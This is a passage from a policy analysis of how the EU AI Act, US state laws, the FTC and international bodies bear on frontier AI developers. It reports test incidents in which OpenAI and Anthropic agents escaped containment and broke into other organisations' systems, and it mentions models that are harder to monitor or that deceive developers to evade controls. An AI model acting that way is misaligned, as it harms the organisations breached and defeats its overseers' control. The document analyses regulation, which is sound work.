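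The objection about cost is weaker for frontier developers, because they spend far more on training than on paperwork and many had already promised to write safety frameworks. Small developers are less able to absorb the cost, so the open-source exceptions and the high threshold for adapting a model matter.

Vagueness is a more serious objection, since a company could face a large fine under a standard such as "adequate". But developers also benefit from flexible wording, because a rule precise enough to remove all doubt would have to specify particular tests, which could be out of date within months.

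Civil-society groups mostly argue that the experts conceded too much. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that large developers had privileged access to the drafters, including their own workshops. Organisations of authors, musicians and other rightsholders later called the Code and the training-data template a missed opportunity to protect their work.

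The changes to the list of risks give some support to the claim that the Code was diluted, but they don't show that lobbying was the cause. Some technical experts also wanted the Code to concentrate on the dangers most specific to frontier models. The final safety chapter still commits signatories to more than most companies had promised on their own, so the drafters did not give industry everything it wanted.

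### Reliance on developers' own statements

Developers know far more about their models than the AI Office does, and the law depends heavily on what they report. A developer calculates its own training compute, runs most of the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised by Uuk, objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy and safety organisations, wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

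The Commission is limited more by capacity than by law, because it can already demand documents and test models. But it has to know which models to examine. If a developer fails to report that a model has crossed the threshold, for example, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the company, but only after it finds out.

The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a developer's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Employees are probably the better source of information about most frontier risks, because those companies can't see what happens inside the developer's laboratory.

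### Open-source models

A developer qualifies for the open-source exceptions to the documentation requirements only if it lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and publishes the model's weights and information about its design and use. It can't charge for the model itself, but it may sell optional support.

The exceptions don't cover models with systemic risk, so they do little to weaken the law for frontier developers. They still apply to capable models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP that the Commission has not designated as posing systemic risk, and distillation may produce more of these.

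The rules are harder to apply to people who modify a published model. If a developer trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, someone who modifies it becomes the provider of the modified version only by using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards makes it more dangerous but usually takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so whoever does it will normally have no duties under Chapter V. The original developer therefore has to consider the risk that someone will remove the safeguards before publishing the weights.

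### Research and testing before release

The Act also excludes some research. Under Article 2(6), it does not apply to models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8), in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

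The purpose is reasonable, because a university shouldn't need a compliance department to run an experiment, and a company has to test a model before it can know what risks to report. But frontier developers now use unreleased models for months, sometimes for real work inside the company, and a model can cause harm during that time.

Other parts of the law suggest that it covers at least some of this use. Article 55 explicitly includes risks from a model's development, and the Commission counts the main training run as the start of a model's life. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses of ordinary models but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Under recital 25 (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), an AI system that a company uses for research generally remains covered unless the company built it solely for scientific research.

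The case that the Act covers internal work is therefore fairly strong. A company that lets an unreleased model write its software is using the model, not just testing it. The case is weaker for laboratory tests before a model's first release, because Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing, and a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it.

One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duties as beginning at release, when the developer must show how it managed the risks of development. On that reading, the AI Office could examine a dangerous test afterwards but might have no power to stop it. The scope of the exclusion matters for the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents involved.

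## How the EU enforces its rules on AI developers

The European Commission enforces the duties in Chapter V through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, its formal powers have ranged from requesting documents to imposing a fine of several billion euros. In the first four months, it used only the mildest of these powers.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
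| Informal dialogue | Ask a developer how it manages risks | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Request for information | Require documents and answers | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Model evaluation | Test a model, with access to its inner workings | None announced |
| Corrective measures | Require a developer to meet a duty or reduce a risk | None announced |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit a model's availability in the EU or remove it | None announced |
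| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The AI Office can request information or evaluate a model without opening formal proceedings. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

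### Dialogue and requests for information

In an informal dialogue, the AI Office asks questions and the developer chooses what to answer. Under the Act, the Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" about a developer's internal tests and safeguards before it demands access to a model or asks for changes. Dialogue is quick and takes few staff, but the Office can't penalise an evasive answer.

A formal request is harder to avoid. The Office can use one to obtain technical documentation, training-data summaries and reports on a model's risks. The Commission can fine a company that ignores both the first request and a second one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

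Article 101 sets a maximum fine of 3% of turnover for failing to answer or refusing access to a model, not 1% as Christoph states. The maximum for breaking a safety duty is also 3%. If the maximum for withholding evidence were lower, a company that had broken a serious duty might find it cheaper to withhold the evidence than to hand it over.

### Compulsory model evaluations

The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer complies when its documents are not enough to show this. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees. This may include the model's source code and weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation.

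The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging that records what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could study the tests and train its next model to pass them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It must first consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect trade secrets, and the developer can object to the choice.

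A recent contract with an AI developer doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. This is sensible, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them. But the Commission must then decide how much independence to give up in exchange for experience.

### Corrective measures and withdrawal

If the Commission finds a breach, it can require the developer to comply. It can also require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but Article 93 allows this only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission therefore needs to be able to test models well to use this second power.

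A developer may offer commitments instead. The Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Christoph thinks this could produce results without years of litigation, provided the commitments are specific.

In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or order a recall, though a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

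The Commission can also act before it finishes an investigation. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It must first find, on initial evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to being able to stop a release, but the Act does not require developers to get permission before launching a model, so the Commission has to know about the danger in time.

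### The maximum fine for one company

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024. The maximum fine on that turnover would be:

**3% × $350 billion = $10.5 billion**

This is consistent with Christoph's estimate of more than €9 billion. The Commission would base the ceiling on the financial year before its decision, so the ceiling rises as a company grows. It is about ten times the €890 million fine on Google that the Commission had announced by July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

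OpenAI and Anthropic have much lower revenues than Alphabet, so their maximum fines are much lower. For companies growing this quickly, a fine of 3% of the previous year's turnover may be affordable. Losing access to EU customers would probably cost them more.

The AI Act's maximum fine for model developers is lower than the 4% of turnover allowed under the EU's data protection law and the 6% allowed under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. But the Commission fines model developers itself, whereas authorities in 27 countries enforce the data protection law, and some of them have lacked money or applied it inconsistently.

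Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can also see the evidence, with protection for other firms' secrets. If the Commission closes a case without a fine, it can reopen it later, for example if the company supplied misleading information or broke its commitments.

Cases under the Digital Services Act suggest that enforcing the EU's rules on AI developers will take a long time. The largest platforms' duties began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening its case. Christoph argues that the early cases still made platforms take compliance more seriously, because the Commission was asking detailed questions.

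### The EU Scientific Panel

The AI Office can get technical advice from the EU Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, the panel's 60 members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. No more than three members may come from any one country, and they do not have to be EU citizens.

Most panel members work at universities. The others work for organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. All members must be independent of AI developers, and the Commission, unlike the UN, publishes their declarations of interest.

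Publication helps outsiders spot conflicts, but members who research AI safety may still have past ties to developers or strong views about them. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model, so their independence matters more than it would if the panel only gave advice.

The panel's main formal power is the "qualified alert", a reasoned warning to the AI Office. The panel can send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert gives the Office a ground for evaluating the model, and the Office must consider whether to act, but the Act does not oblige it to use any of its powers. Companies that build on a developer's model can also file complaints with the Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

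The Commission has not announced any alert from the panel. Neither its page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, nor its report on the panel's meeting later that month mentions one. An alert could contain trade secrets, so the panel may have sent one that the Commission didn't announce.

The panel has already influenced enforcement in a less formal way. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that help improve AI.

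Members warned that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports these statements, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews article in detail.

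The panel then helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel would have gained little by sending an alert about incidents the Office was already examining. An alert will be more useful when the panel notices a danger that the Office has missed or is reluctant to pursue.

### The first requests in August 2026

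The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The main ones required developers of the most advanced models to answer questions about safety and security, and more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

The questions on safety and security went to only some of the leading developers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close contact with others. She did not name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

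The Commission asked the developers about:

- how they protect models and the physical equipment that runs them, so that neither people nor an AI system can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

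These questions cover several subjects on which the summit pledges were vague. The AI Office can require a company to describe what access it gives evaluators and then judge whether that access meets the company's legal duty.

The copyright requests were more routine and went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year, yet many companies had published few details or nothing. This suggests that developers don't reliably publish even a required document unless regulators actively enforce the duty.

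Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the period before August as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the AI Office now expects developers to have classified their models, written the documentation and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In two incidents that became public in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic models under test gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. OpenAI informed the AI Office about its incident. Anthropic disclosed its incident on 31 July, two days before the Commission's new powers took effect (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

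Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent each company a formal request, according to Euronews. The Commission's own account, published on 25 November, lists three subjects:

- every instance in which a model breached containment
- whether any of these breaches affected the EU
- what the company had changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices as a result

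The question about every breach is especially useful because outsiders learned about the summer incidents largely from the companies' own disclosures, and the Scientific Panel worries that there are others. A company can decide not to publish an embarrassing incident, but it risks a fine if it leaves the incident out of its answer to the Commission.

According to Uuk's summary, by late November the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could help the AI Office judge whether a developer could detect the next breach in time.

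On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the cases could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". Neither company immediately commented to Bloomberg, and the Commission had not announced any proceedings by 6 December.

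Opening a case would formally start the procedure that can lead to a fine, but it would not mean that either company had broken the law. The Commission has made no such finding.

### Whether the research exemption covers the incidents

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Commission can punish either company.

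Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks lawmakers did not foresee agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

This fits the wording of Article 2(8). A company puts a product into service by supplying it for use, and neither developer intended to supply anyone with a model that would attack them. The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that probably doesn't help the Commission, because the Act defines such a test as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

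A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, accepted part of this argument, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and OpenAI's incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

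The comparison supports giving a regulator this power, but it doesn't show where lawmakers granted it. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether a model has been placed on the market or put into service, not on whom it has harmed. The Commission's best reply is probably that lawmakers wanted to exempt research inside a laboratory and had no reason to exempt its effects on people outside. EU courts often consider a law's purpose as well as its wording, so this argument could succeed.

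A second argument concerns the company's risk management rather than the escape itself. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, so if a company later released a model involved in an incident, the Commission could ask how it had managed those risks.

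This argument has a firmer basis in the text, but it works less well for a model that a company never releases. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident was a research model for internal use only. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models a company keeps in-house. If that is right, the Commission could examine how OpenAI used the model internally without having to treat the model's escape as a release.

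Incident reporting raises a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not require reports of future ones. Herbosch sits on the EU Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office on these cases. OpenAI's report to the Office doesn't settle whether the Act required one, since a careful company might report an incident even if it doubted that it had to.

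The timing may cause another dispute. Developers' duties already applied when the companies disclosed the incidents in July, but the Commission couldn't fine developers until 2 August. A company could argue that the Commission can't penalise it for conduct before that date. The Commission could partly avoid this problem by focusing on failures that continued afterwards, such as not correcting an inadequate risk assessment.

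The AI Office can question both companies before these disputes are resolved. Both sell models in the EU, and the Office is entitled to know how they manage the risks. But if it fines either company, that company can challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice, which will have the final say on the exemption.

### Staff and technical capacity

Estimates of the AI Office's enforcement staff vary because people count different teams. The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said about 35 people worked on enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

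McNeil described a new team of 38 additional people. According to Soares, however, the Commission had only proposed those posts, and they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if the Office gets all of them, it will have far fewer people working on these models than the minimum of 160 that Pour Demain recommends by 2030.

Two teams of this size can send questions to a few dozen companies, but it is much less clear whether they could run deep evaluations of several frontier models while building a legal case that will survive in court. Their Office's workload has also grown because it now supervises many products that developers build on their own models.

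Touzet wants the Office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models. This makes sense, because one serious failure at such a company could do more damage than dozens of late copyright summaries. But if the Office ignores smaller companies for long, they will learn that they can safely skip their duties.

Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the Scientific Panel includes specialists in cyberattacks, evaluation and loss of control. But the panel first met in person on 23 November, when it was still deciding what its initial work on these subjects should cover. Christoph also points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

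### Political pressure from the United States

Both companies that may face the first cases are American. After the Commission fined Google €890 million, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A large AI fine could prompt a similar response, and EU governments that fear tariffs might urge the Commission to settle.

The Commission has used its milder powers despite the pressure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it sent requests to leading developers within weeks of Trump's threat, and that Virkkunen has promised to continue enforcing the rules. But requests place little burden on companies, so they are weak evidence of how the Commission would behave when deciding on a fine or withdrawal.

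American politics may also have become less hostile to EU enforcement. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The US Federal Trade Commission is itself investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would be harder for the US government to present European questions about them as an attack on American business.

Many of the Commission's critics want it to move faster. In July, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission in their November open letter to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

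The Commission has not been slow so far by the standard of the Digital Services Act. It sent its first requests within three weeks and may open its first cases within six months. Opening cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would show it is willing to confront leading American developers. A compulsory evaluation would better test its technical capacity, because the AI Office would have to find problems that a company had not already disclosed.

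## Binding law outside the EU and proposals for an international supervisor

Developers also have legal duties outside the EU, mostly under the laws of individual countries or US states. The first international treaty on AI has added little to these duties so far, because it binds only countries and too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

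The Council of Europe, best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Japan and Canada, helped negotiate it. In the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each state that ratifies agrees to have measures for:

- keeping AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations
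- protecting democratic processes and the independence of judges
- giving people enough information to contest a decision made with AI, and an authority to complain to
- identifying and reducing risks, with tests before a system's first use "where appropriate"

It must also consider whether to ban uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Many states could ratify without passing a new law. Most articles let a state "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe (2024) confirms in its explanatory report that existing laws can be enough and that non-binding guidance can count as a measure. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights.

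This flexibility makes the convention easier to join, and its preamble anticipates more specific agreements later. A more precise protocol could follow, as one did for the ozone layer. None is under negotiation, so for now each government largely decides how much the convention requires.

### The choice over private companies

The convention gives states the most freedom in how they regulate private companies. A state must apply the convention to its own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, including a developer that sells a chatbot to the public, it must "address risks and impacts", but it may do so either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

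The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, so its ratification gives developers no new duties. Ukraine chose other measures but did not describe them in its declaration.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the clause as unclear and argues that this is especially serious because companies develop and deploy so much of the technology. The criticism is fair, because one state that ratified the treaty could regulate developers while another published voluntary advice. The second state would still have to show that its advice fits the convention's purpose, but no court is responsible for deciding whether it does.

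The convention also has three exemptions. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though they are still expected to respect international law. Opinio Juris notes that this exemption applies whatever type of organisation carries out the activities, so it would cover a developer working for an intelligence agency. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all.

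The third exemption is for research on systems that are not yet available for use, and is narrower than the equivalent in Article 2(8) of the AI Act. It does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a company's systems could easily expose people's private data, so it would be easier to argue that the convention covers a case like the Hugging Face incident than that the AI Act does. Even then, the convention would place the duty on the state, not on OpenAI.

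### Checks on states, and ratification

Each state must set up an independent body with enough power and money to oversee compliance at home. The state must also report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it can't penalise anyone. On the four tests, the convention therefore does better than a summit declaration on checking, though it checks the conduct of governments rather than developers.

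None of this machinery exists yet because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed, according to a Council of Europe notice. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. If four more signatories, including three members, ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

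The Council of Europe says in a leaflet that the convention's signatories include all G7 members. This is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, which have not signed separately. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified. China has not signed. The two countries with the most frontier developers therefore have no duties under the convention, and will have none when it takes effect unless they ratify or join it.

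### State laws in California and New York

American states have gone much further in turning company pledges into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea has a national law, the AI Basic Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
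|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| Threshold for safety duties | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, plus further criteria |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor for incidents, send results to the science ministry |
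| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| International standards | Developers must describe how they incorporate them | Similar wording | The government must cooperate with standards bodies |

The California safety framework covers largely the same topics as the one companies promised at Seoul. A large developer has to explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which mitigations it uses, how it secures its model weights and how it uses outside assessors. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

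Unlike the Seoul pledge, SB 53 legally requires a company to follow the framework it published and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about doing so. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks either rule. But the developer still sets the thresholds, and the law has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks stay too high, unless the company has put that promise in its own framework.

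Two other parts of SB 53 bear on the incidents of summer 2026. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This requirement covers unreleased models more clearly than the AI Act does. The duty to report incidents is narrower. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that hurt nobody might well not qualify.

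California requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. This gives soft law some legal force, though not much. A company that has written that it follows a particular standard can face a penalty for not following it, but a standard doesn't become compulsory just because an international body adopts it.

The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of turnover for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest to which the full duties apply, while the EU maximum is at least 3%. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and a lawsuit from a state attorney general is slow and embarrassing. But the fine alone would do little to deter a company that saw a large commercial advantage in breaking its framework.

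New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law has neither the ban nor the larger fines. It closely follows California's law, so developers don't face two conflicting sets of rules. It also creates a dedicated office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

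### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit. Lawmakers had been working on AI bills for years, so the summit was probably not the main reason it passed. The Act goes well beyond frontier safety. It also supports the AI industry, requires labels on AI-generated content and sets rules for high-impact uses such as hiring and lending. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in the country.

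The duty to manage risk resembles Article 55 of the AI Act, but its threshold is ten times higher and its penalty is very small. If a developer neglects this duty, the science ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only for ignoring the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would comply mainly to keep a good relationship with the ministry, or because it already does similar work for the EU and California.

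### Federal attempts to override state law

The US federal government has tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to identify state laws they considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that have them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would replace many state rules.

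Supporters of a single national law reasonably argue that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. The argument is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which have similar wording and apply in full only to very large companies. It would also be stronger if the federal government were proposing equivalent safety duties. President Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, according to Tanner and colleagues, but his order doesn't directly mention testing.

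An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can set SB 53 aside, and the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 will probably make it harder to pass a broad override of state laws unless it also imposes federal safety duties.

### Older laws that reach developers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI developers under a law that long predates AI and lets it act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations, which began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received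 similar demands.

The FTC didn't need a summit declaration or a new statute to act, because consumer protection law applies to AI developers as it does to other companies. That law also gives some force to voluntary pledges. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and it doesn't, the statement may be deceptive. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

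But consumer law is of limited use here. It covers what companies tell customers and how they treat them, so it suits a false safety claim better than a dangerous experiment that the company never mentioned. For a first violation, the FTC can usually do no more than order the company to change the practice, and it can seek fines only if the company then breaks the order. The agency has not announced any finding against either company.

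Export law has had a faster and more drastic effect on frontier models than any international AI declaration. In June 2026, an American export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The ban also worried other governments, because it showed that the US government could cut their companies off from models they relied on.

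### Canada's Technology Stability Board

The Anthropic shutdown led Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, to compare dependence on a few powerful AI models to the links between banks that spread the financial crisis of 2008. Carney had run the central banks of Canada and England, and had chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the world's financial regulators. In September 2026 he drew on this comparison when he said that a global "technology stability" body similar to the FSB would make sense.

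His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 and G20 counterparts that month. He said the board would evaluate AI models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

This was a large change for Solomon. According to paNOW, he took office in 2025 promising not to "over-index" on regulation and saying that Canada wouldn't act alone if the United States and China weren't interested. The new proposal is partly consistent with that position, since an international board would have Canada act with other countries, but the United States still isn't interested.

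Canada has not published a charter, a list of members or a budget for the board. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, three European AI policy groups asked EU leaders in November to support the board. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that something needed to be in place very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### Financial and nuclear models of supervision

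The G20 created the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis. It has no treaty behind it, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and it influences banks in three steps:

1. Members agree on a standard, often one written by a more specialised committee.
2. Each member writes the standard into its own country's rules.
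3. Officials from other members review whether it did so and publish what they find.

Every year, for example, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the global financial system. National regulators then require those banks to hold extra capital. The FSB has no authority over a bank that refuses, but the bank's own regulator can fine it or take away its licence.

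The board has also begun to deal with AI. In June 2026 it consulted on 12 "sound practices" to help financial firms adopt the technology, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 countries that they lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). Both actions are typical of the FSB, which can advise and warn but can't order anyone to act.

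Peer review has limits even in finance. The United States, the EU and the UK all missed the agreed January 2023 deadline for the last part of the bank capital rules drawn up after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments comply with Financial Stability Board standards they broadly agree with, but delay when their banks object strongly enough.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material they find, take samples, and install cameras and seals. If a state breaks its agreement with the IAEA, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

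| | Financial Stability Board | International Atomic Energy Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A charter with no legal force | A founding treaty, and binding agreements with states |
| Who does the checking | Officials from other members | The agency's own inspectors |
| What they check | A country's rules and how it applies them | Nuclear sites and material |
| If a country falls short | Criticism in a public report | Possible referral to the Security Council |

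Inspections would give an AI supervisor much better information than peer review, but the comparison with nuclear inspections has two serious problems. First, inspectors can measure a physical substance like uranium, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them onto a few disks. Second, inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, but they would learn only how much computing power a developer has, not what its models can do.

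The other problem is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept the same inspections as other members. In AI, these two countries would be the main ones to inspect. Tanner and colleagues report the UN Scientific Panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An inspectorate that exempted both would miss about nine-tenths of that computing power.

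Carney's choice of the FSB as a model is sensible because governments could set up such a board without a treaty. But the FSB depends on national regulators who already have power over banks. Most countries have no equivalent for AI developers, so the board's standards would have no more force there than a declaration. Solomon also wants his board to evaluate models before release, whereas the FSB doesn't inspect banks itself. To do this, the board would need either the developers' permission, which the testing institutes rely on now, or laws in the countries where developers build their models.

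### The joint statement at the UN

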